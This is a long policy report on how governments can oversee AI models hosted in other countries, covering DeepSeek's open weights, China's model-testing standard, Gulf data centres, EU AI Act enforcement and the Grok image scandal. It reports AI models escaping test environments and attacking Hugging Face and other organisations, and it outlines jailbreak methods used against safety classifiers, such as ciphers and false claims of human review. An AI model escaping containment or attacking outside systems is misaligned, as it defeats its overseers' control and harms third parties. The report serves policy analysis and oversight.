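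*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

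In late 2026 the best open-weight models were therefore about half a year behind at hacking, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was probably further behind in general ability. A ministry with a fixed copy can catch up only if DeepSeek or another developer publishes new weights.

DeepSeek may not always release its models' weights. On 3 December it published a policy that requires a separate approval before it releases the weights of a model approved for its online service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the conditions could keep the weights of DeepSeek's most capable models private. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with leading closed models. China's commerce ministry has also proposed requiring its approval before developers share frontier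 models abroad, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology (Brand and Lambert, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, 2026). Neither measure can take back the copies of R1 and V4 that people already have.

### Other people's copies

A government with its own copy of a DeepSeek model has more control over that copy than over any closed model, but it gains no control over copies that others hold.

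| Power | DeepSeek's own service | A ministry's own copy | A stranger's copy in the same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| See records of use | DeepSeek | The ministry | The stranger, who may keep none |
| Test the model | Anyone, from outside | The ministry, in full | Officials can test the original, but not the stranger's altered version |
| Learn of changes | DeepSeek | The ministry, which makes them | The stranger |
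| Change behaviour | DeepSeek | The ministry | The stranger |
| Stop the model | DeepSeek; a state can restrict access | The ministry | Officials, if they can find the machine |

Officials have power over organisations they already regulate. If a bank in Milan used an altered R1 to decide on loans, Italian regulators could demand the bank's tests and records and order it to stop using the model, wherever the servers were. The ministry's own tests of the original model would also help, because its staff would know that model's faults and what to ask the bank.

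Undeclared copies are much harder to find. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing websites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which American officials could at least locate and replace. A company can download a model, retrain it, rename it and build it into another product, whose buyers may never learn where the model came from. The largest models need servers that only some companies own, so a government could ask cloud operators what their customers are running. But DeepSeek has also published small versions of R1, some of which run on a laptop.

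In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from civilian federal purchasing. Brand and Lambert note that it is unclear how the order applies to DeepSeek models that other companies have retrained, or to models trained on DeepSeek's answers. It is unclear, for example, whether the order covers Microsoft's version of R1, which is mostly DeepSeek's work but was altered and renamed by an American company.

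South Korea had regulated DeepSeek's app more successfully than most countries. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of the country's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek may have records of the attack in China if they reached the model through its own service. If they ran their own copy instead, the only records were on their own machines, and neither DeepSeek nor the South Korean government could have switched it off remotely.

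## Local hosting in China and in the Gulf states

DeepSeek has to satisfy Chinese regulators before the Chinese public can use its chatbot, and the regulators can question the company about its training data as well as the chatbot's answers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building some of the world's largest AI data centres, but American companies will run many of the servers and train the most capable models on them. Both countries host inference, but the Chinese government has far more power over the models.

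### China's rules for public AI services

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone offering an AI service to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model only for its own staff is exempt, as is a university that uses one only for research.

Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes violence or spreads false information. A provider that finds its service has produced illegal content must remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Providers must also report users who break the law and keep records of what they did.

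A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This requirement covers most public chatbots. The CAC and other agencies can inspect a provider and require it to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the agencies can suspend the service.

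None of these duties depends on where the servers are. The Measures also cover services offered from abroad, and the CAC can ask other agencies to block those that break the rules.

The requirement to keep data in China comes from other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large amounts of personal information must store it in mainland China. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally needs a government security review before sending abroad the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information about more than 10,000. A popular chatbot could easily reach either number. Companies also need official permission to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. Foreign investigators therefore have trouble getting logs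 that Chinese investigators can get from a local company.

### The tests a model has to pass

In February 2024, TC260, a government standards committee, published the numerical definition of a safe model that the Measures lack, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document required providers to test their models and submit a report with their filing. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

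The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and, for services such as medical advice, inaccurate answers. A developer works through the tests in roughly this order:

1. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, it may not use the source. It checks again after collecting the data.
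2. It filters all the training data. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data must find 98% clean.
3. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, another of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and a third of at least 500 that it must answer. It updates all three every month.
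4. It puts a random selection from each bank to the model and counts the failures.
5. After any important update to the model, it assesses safety again.

Developers that use foreign training data must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard gives no ratio.

Suppose a company in Shanghai tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples allowed. It fails, retrains the model and tries again.

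| Test | Questions | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 945 |
| Refusals of questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 288 | 282 |
| Refusals of questions it must answer | 300 | At most 15 | 21 | 12 |

On the first attempt, the chatbot fails because it refuses 7% of the questions it should answer, above the 5% limit. Retraining lowers this to 4%, but the chatbot now refuses only 94% of the questions it must refuse, below the 95% minimum. It fails again because a model has to pass every test.

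The model must answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything political. The model has to discuss these subjects without producing anything on the list of prohibited content.

### How well the tests predict behaviour

Three hundred questions give only a rough measure of how often a model refuses. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions in the long run should fail, but would pass about one time in ten by luck.

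A larger problem is that developers write their own test questions and may train on them. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. A model could learn to handle those questions without becoming safer on new ones. Updating the questions monthly helps only if the new ones differ enough from the old.

Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC was putting large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects, to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and had taken months to pass. Officials can evidently use the review to hold back a model, but developers may have to guess what is being measured.

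The CAC publishes the names of services that complete a filing but not their scores, so outsiders cannot compare the scores with later behaviour. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's unfiltered weights provide some indirect evidence, because the 90% pass mark also applies to a model's output before filtering. R1-0528 did badly when CAISI used a jailbreak. The Chinese pass marks do not require jailbreak testing, so a model could pass in China and still be easy to misuse.

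The political rules seem to have had more effect, judging by R1's evasions. But Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship was much lighter in English, even though the standard requires test questions in every language a service supports. Regulators probably learn more from the tests about how a model answers ordinary questions in Chinese than about how it behaves under attack or in other languages.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The standard is also formally only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, although it supports a compulsory filing.

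### More than a thousand filed services

Providers had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration, open to applications that use a model someone else has already filed. At the end of June the totals were 988 and 598, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations grew by 60% in four months and filings by 26%, which suggests that much of the growth is in new products built on existing models.

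Every application must display the name of the model it uses and a filing or registration number. If a model turns out to have a dangerous fault, officials can use these numbers to find the products that depend on it. Italy had no such system when it acted against DeepSeek's app, and would have struggled to find every Italian product built on R1.

In July 2026, the CAC also began keeping a separate list of filings for models that run on phones. Its latest notice lists three more of these models and one service that imitates human companionship.

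### What comes from having the developer at home

Chinese officials could seize a server running Alibaba's Qwen models and obtain the weights and any logs stored there. They would learn little about the training data, because running a model does not require it. They could stop that server, but would need skilled engineers to correct the model. Alibaba has such engineers and the training records, and its headquarters are in Hangzhou.

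The government also has power over those engineers as individuals. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A foreign company could place its servers in China and keep its senior researchers in California, where Chinese officials could not restrict their travel.

Even where a model is trained matters less for oversight than where the company is based. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia's best chips. The Chinese government can still ask Alibaba about a model trained in Malaysia, because the company's managers and most of its business are in China. Malaysia can search the data centre, but it cannot make Alibaba retrain Qwen for users in Beijing.

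Local hosting makes some of China's powers easier to use. Chinese police can copy a log in Hangzhou without another country's help, and a foreign government cannot switch off a Chinese company's servers there. But the duties that affect a model's behaviour fall on whoever offers it to the Chinese public. Apple's attempt to offer AI features in China shows how those duties work for a foreign company.

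### Apple's two years of waiting

Apple has stored Chinese users' iCloud data in China since 2018, with a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, and keeps the encryption keys there too. Despite this local hosting, Chinese customers had to wait two years longer than Americans for Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, which launched in the United States in October 2024.

Outside China, Apple lets users pass questions to ChatGPT through Siri. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available in China, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support* (2026). This is partly because of Chinese rules and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. Apple talked to several Chinese companies and chose Alibaba, whose chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the deal in February 2025. Alibaba was to censor and filter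 the AI's output to meet government requirements, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*.

On 31 March 2026, some iPhone users in mainland China found Apple Intelligence in their settings. Apple blamed a software fault and withdrew the feature. City News Service reported that users who had already downloaded the model lost access. Apple said a launch would depend on regulatory approval. The model was on phones in China, but Apple could switch it off remotely, and the prospect of approval gave the company a good reason to do so.

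Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing on 8 July, according to *国行苹果AI功能完成备案，合作方包括阿里* (陈, 2026). Apple's service was one of seven for phones in the same notice. The others came from five Chinese manufacturers and Samsung, another foreign company, according to *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* (王, 2026).

In addition to the filing, putting Alibaba's models on iPhones required separate permits, which the industry ministry granted in October, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The same article reports that the government must approve later updates to the models. In November Apple completed another step to cover iPads and Mac laptops, according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). As of 2 December, the public launch was scheduled for later that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence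 features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

The approved version runs on Apple's own models and offers Qwen inside Siri and the writing tools (Constantin, 2026, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*). It leaves out Apple's rebuilt assistant, Siri AI. Three people told Reuters that Apple had trained a model specifically for China with Alibaba's support, which would make Apple the first foreign company with approval to offer its own model there. It is unclear how much Apple had to disclose about the training.

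Many of these features run on the phone itself, without a data centre, and the Chinese standard covers this case too. It requires providers to review the model's answers with tools such as lists of banned keywords, update those lists when the phone is online, and keep safety logs that the user's device can upload or export. The place of sale mattered more than where the model ran. According to BGR's summary, the Chinese requirements applied only to devices bought in China, so a visitor could bring the ordinary version from Paris and use it in Beijing.

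China could insist on these rules because Apple wanted to sell phones there. The country accounts for a significant share of Apple's revenue, and Huawei and other local rivals already offered AI features. Apple might have left the features out in a small country with the same rules.

### American models on Emirati soil

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced a campus for AI data centres with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building through its data centre company, Khazna. OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips.

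G42, which owns the buildings, has close ties to the Emirati government. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. In October 2025 G42 said that construction was well under way and that the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE, would be ready in 2026.

Under a separate, older arrangement, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft also runs its own cloud in the UAE, where it uses its chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In November 2025 it put its total spending in the country between 2023 and 2029 at $15.2 billion and announced another 200 megawatts of capacity with Khazna, due before the end of 2026.

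UAE officials can enter these buildings, and G42 could cut off the electricity, but this gives the UAE no more control over how GPT or Claude behaves than Sweden had over Fable 5.

The UAE does have developers of its own, including the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that trains the Falcon models and publishes many of their weights. The government can direct that training, inspect the data and decide when to release a new version. Local chips help because the institute needs computing power to train models. But the government's control comes from employing the researchers, and hosting GPT in the country would not add to it.

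### The conditions attached to the chips

Since 2023 American companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Washington can attach conditions and refuse later shipments, so it has power over a data centre in Abu Dhabi even if an Emirati company owns the building.

The department gave Microsoft one such licence in late 2024. Axios reported that Microsoft had to keep out people connected to organisations on a US trade blacklist, people from countries under an American arms embargo, and anyone working for the Chinese government or a company based in China. American officials had written these rules for who could enter a building in the UAE.

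Microsoft later disclosed that its licences under the Biden administration had covered the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. G42 had to wait until November 2025 for approval to buy its own chips, when Commerce authorised it and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, so American officials would receive information about data centres that Emirati and Saudi companies control.

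The US government was also worried about the weights. In May 2024 Smith told Reuters that Microsoft's deal with G42 might eventually involve sending model weights to the UAE, and that nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running. He described a possible "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre with its own restrictions on entry. It would be meant to protect the weights from people in the host country, possibly including its government. Confidential computing could serve the same purpose.

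The UAE could, in principle, send soldiers into a data centre. They might obtain the weights of one version of a model, but the country would probably lose American chips, updates and engineers. That loss would be serious because data centres need new chips every few years. Washington could also interrupt the supply before the UAE acted, with an order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June.

### Why the Gulf governments want the data centres

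Gulf governments say they host foreign models mainly to build industries that will earn money as demand for oil declines, rather than to oversee the models. They can offer land, capital and cheap energy. OpenAI said at the launch of Stargate UAE that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half of the world's population. The UAE hopes to sell computing to that region much as it already sells air travel through Dubai.

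Hosting American companies' data centres also helps the UAE secure chips of its own. Under the 2025 agreement, it promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it would host. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country.

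A data centre may also give a government political influence if it is large enough that the AI company depends on it. When Sweden lost Fable 5, it had one copy of a model that AWS could easily serve from elsewhere. OpenAI could not quickly replace a gigawatt of computing in Abu Dhabi, so it would have a reason to listen if the Emirati government threatened to close the site. The UAE could use this influence to ask for early access to a model or changes in its answers. However, the threat would also hurt G42, which needs OpenAI's business, and might deter other investors.

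China also has economic reasons for its rules. In the 2023 Measures, the government promises to give development and security equal weight, and the licensing of foreign models protects Chinese developers from competition at home. But China built a detailed system for testing models, while the main security rules in the Gulf agreements cover the chips and who may use them.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

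Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some of its authority over the data it hosts. On 14 April 2025, its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under another country's law, at sites often called data embassies.

Estonia opened the first data embassy in Luxembourg, under a treaty the two countries signed in 2017. It keeps copies of important state records there in case of a cyberattack or an invasion. As with an ordinary embassy, Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Saudi Arabia's draft law would extend this arrangement to companies through three kinds of hub.

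| Type of hub | Who would use it | Which law would govern the data |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services | That government's law, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | A company operating with the foreign government's agreement | The foreign country's law, under a similar treaty |
| Virtual | Customers of a cloud provider in Saudi Arabia | The law of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia has approved |

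Suppose Germany became an approved country and a Munich hospital stored its records in a virtual hub in Riyadh. A German court could issue an order about the records, and Saudi authorities would help enforce it, but Saudi police could not demand the records under ordinary Saudi law. Saudi Arabia would have deliberately given up one of the main powers a state usually has within its territory.

Saudi Arabia expects investment in return. Foreign customers might otherwise avoid its data centres because they fear its government, courts or censorship rules. The kingdom would keep the jobs, electricity sales and some influence over the customers, because they could not move a large data centre quickly in a dispute.

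A data embassy would not remove every other government's authority. If the hospital used an American cloud company, US investigators could still send that company an order under the CLOUD Act. The chips might also be in Riyadh under an American export licence that limits who can use them.

The commission took comments on the draft until 14 May 2025, and Saudi Arabia had not adopted it by the end of that year. Even if it does, the private and extended hubs will need treaties with other governments. Those governments will have to decide whether they trust Saudi Arabia not to enter the buildings, which it could do at any time.

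## Regulating a model hosted elsewhere: the EU AI Act and Grok

China could hold back Apple's AI features for two years because Apple wanted to sell phones there. Other governments have used the same kind of power over models that run abroad. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. xAI restricted the product worldwide within days. Since August, the European Commission has had the legal power to question developers about any general-purpose model they offer in the EU, test the model and have it withdrawn.

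### Which developers the AI Act covers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text of the law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*. A company does this when it first makes the model available there, whether or not it charges for it. The location of the servers doesn't matter. If Anthropic sells Fable 5 to a bank in Madrid, the Act applies even if the model runs only in Virginia. Hosting alone would probably not bring a model under the Act, for example if AWS ran it in Stockholm only for customers in Canada.

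A developer based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Article 54, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules to resign and tell the AI Office why. Officials can therefore get the documents from someone in the EU without searching a data centre.

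Developers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text.

DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, uses about 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold, and R1's further training added little. So DeepSeek probably needed no European representative for R1, although the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. DeepSeek also has until August 2027 to bring R1 into compliance, because the law gives a transition period to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

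### What the Commission can demand

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for its model documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because officials need reliable information about a model to judge whether its developer is meeting its duties.

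If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through a programming interface or to source code. The European Commission's more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, goes much further. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for everything the developer's own employees can use. Testers may inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers did.

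The developer must provide this access even if the servers are in Virginia, though it could refuse the same access to most other governments. But none of these provisions lets officials enter a data centre, so the Commission would still depend on the developer to connect it to the right model.

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

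*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

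| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| See records of use | Request those it needs to check compliance | The developer may have kept none |
| Test the model | Demand access, including to the weights | It must meet the legal conditions for an evaluation |
| Learn of changes | Request current documentation | It does not approve each update |
| Change behaviour | Request measures to reduce a risk | The developer has to make the change |
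| Stop the model | Request withdrawal from the EU market | The model can stay on sale elsewhere |

Even if Anthropic stopped offering Fable 5 to Europeans, AWS could in principle keep running it on European servers for customers on other continents.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it intends to use the new powers when talks are not enough.

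### The questions about escaped agents

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

In August, the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed them but did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

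On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission had asked whether companies ran models in environments the models could not escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

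*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether any EU organisations were among the victims. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

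American companies have therefore had to answer European questions about their experiments, wherever the computers were. But five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and it is unclear whether the Act covers such experiments.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies' best defence is in Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market. It also excludes models developed and used only for scientific research. Several lawyers argued in October that these exclusions put the summer's incidents outside the Commission's authority. Recital 97, in the law's introduction, supports their argument by excluding from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used only for research, development and prototyping before release.

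Good policy reasons support such an exclusion. A university should be able to train an experimental model without preparing documents for customers it will never have. Developers also need to run risky tests to find out what a model can do. If every failed test could lead to a fine, they might test less or hide the results.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exclusion can end before a public launch, because the Act can apply once a company puts a system into use internally or once people in the EU use its output. On this reading, a model that OpenAI's engineers use every day to write code is no longer only an object of research. Recital 97 also gives this reading some support, because it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles.

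The Act also imposes duties before a model is released. According to the European Commission, a company must report a model once it knows the model will be among the most advanced. Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

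The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that escapes by accident and breaks into Hugging Face has reached the real world, but it does not fit this definition well, so the exclusion may still apply.

The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on sale when it escaped, or if the developer later released it without addressing the risk, than if the developer never released it. Rules on hacking and civil liability may still apply, because Article 2 requires even research that the Act excludes to comply with other EU law. But those rules would not give the AI Office access to the weights.

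### Grok's image editor in January 2026

In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by xAI, added a button that let people edit images in other users' posts with Grok. Many used it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of Grok's images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

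| Date in 2026 | What governments and the company did |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing. French ministers referred the images to prosecutors. |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X urgently and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation. |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. |
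| 9 January | X limited image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers. |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocked Grok, the first country to do so. |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocked it too. |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X. |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI. X announced tighter limits on images of real people. |
| 21 January | The Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, said it would restore access. |
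| 23 January | Malaysia lifted its block. |
| 26 January | The Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok. |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifted its block on conditions. |

Malaysia's regulator sent notices to X and xAI before blocking the service. It found from their replies that the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images, which would not have stopped Grok from making them. Ofcom had to show that X might have broken the Online Safety Act, for example by failing to assess the risks of illegal content or to remove it quickly. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or to order advertisers and payment companies to stop dealing with it.

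The EU could not yet use its AI Act powers, so the Commission used the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission asked whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. French police, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris office on 3 February. Their power to search was territorial, but it applied to the office and did not require a server in France.

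The EU would have more options today. The AI Office now supervises AI systems offered by the developer of the underlying model and those built into very large platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Grok on X fits both descriptions. An amendment to the AI Act also bans systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December.

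### Which changes were worldwide

X and xAI made some changes for everyone and others only for certain countries.

| Change | Where it applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X makes and edits images only for subscribers (9 January) | Worldwide | Free users could still use the separate app, the website and the edit button on X |
| The account refuses to edit real people into bikinis and similar clothes, even for subscribers (14 January) | Worldwide | The separate app and website |
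| Grok on X refuses to generate new images of real people in such clothes (14 January) | Only where these images are illegal | Users in other countries |
| xAI promises to remove image-manipulation tools (by 21 January) | The Philippines | Users in other countries |

Musk presented the differences in Grok's rules between countries as company policy. He wrote that in the United States Grok should allow partial nudity of imaginary adults, following American film standards, and that the rules elsewhere would depend on each country's laws.

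The 9 January restriction came before any country had blocked Grok, so the blocks cannot have caused it. British ministers dismissed the restriction, saying it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The larger changes of 14 January followed blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia, Ofcom's investigation and California's announcement. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Because all this pressure came in the same week, it is impossible to say how much either block achieved alone. The local promise to the Philippines is better evidence that a block can work, because it was a condition of restoring access there.

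Reporters soon found gaps. Around 16 January, Guardian reporters used the separate Grok app to turn photographs of clothed women into sexualised videos, which they could then post on X. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With samples this small, a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests.

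Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had therefore restored access to Grok, or were about to, while reporters could still make it produce such images. The reporters were in other countries, so the local limits may have worked better in South-East Asia. But a regulator with only a company's letter and a few trial prompts cannot know whether the company has fixed a fault. The Commission's new right to see the weights and classifiers would have helped with that check.

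Legal powers over a platform may also not extend to a related chatbot. Ofcom could investigate what X's users shared, but it said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images because the Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot.

### Testing by consent in Britain

Britain also examines models before release, through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body with no power to give developers orders. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026.

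In September 2025, Anthropic described the access it had given the institute and its American counterpart for testing earlier Claude models. Testers could try several versions of a safety classifier before its release and see the scores it gave to requests. Anthropic also gave them internal documents on how the protections worked and models without safeguards. The testers got past one version by hiding harmful requests in a cipher, and another by falsely stating that a person had already reviewed the exchange. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different requests, which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards.

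This is better access than an ordinary customer gets, and it came early enough to change the product. The arrangement works partly because it is voluntary. Developers get free help from skilled testers and can speak openly without giving evidence that could be used to fine them.

However, AISI cannot demand the weights, see the training data, delay a launch or require a developer to fix what it finds. In 2025, Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking an earlier promise on safety testing, but AISI could not penalise the company. Early testing can also miss problems. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch.

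The Commission can demand deeper access than AISI and punish a refusal, but it has to meet legal conditions and may have no authority over a model still in development. It has also used voluntary access. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the AI Office's powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen said at the time that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, for access would become mandatory in August.

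### What limits a government's power over its market

A government can threaten a developer only with the loss of business the developer wants. The EU has about 450 million people and many rich companies. If a developer earned 15% of its revenue there, a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would equal a fifth of a year's European sales, so paying the fine and staying would be cheaper than leaving. If it earned only 3% there, the fine would equal a whole year's European sales. Leaving would not cancel a fine for past conduct, but it would avoid the future cost of following the rules.

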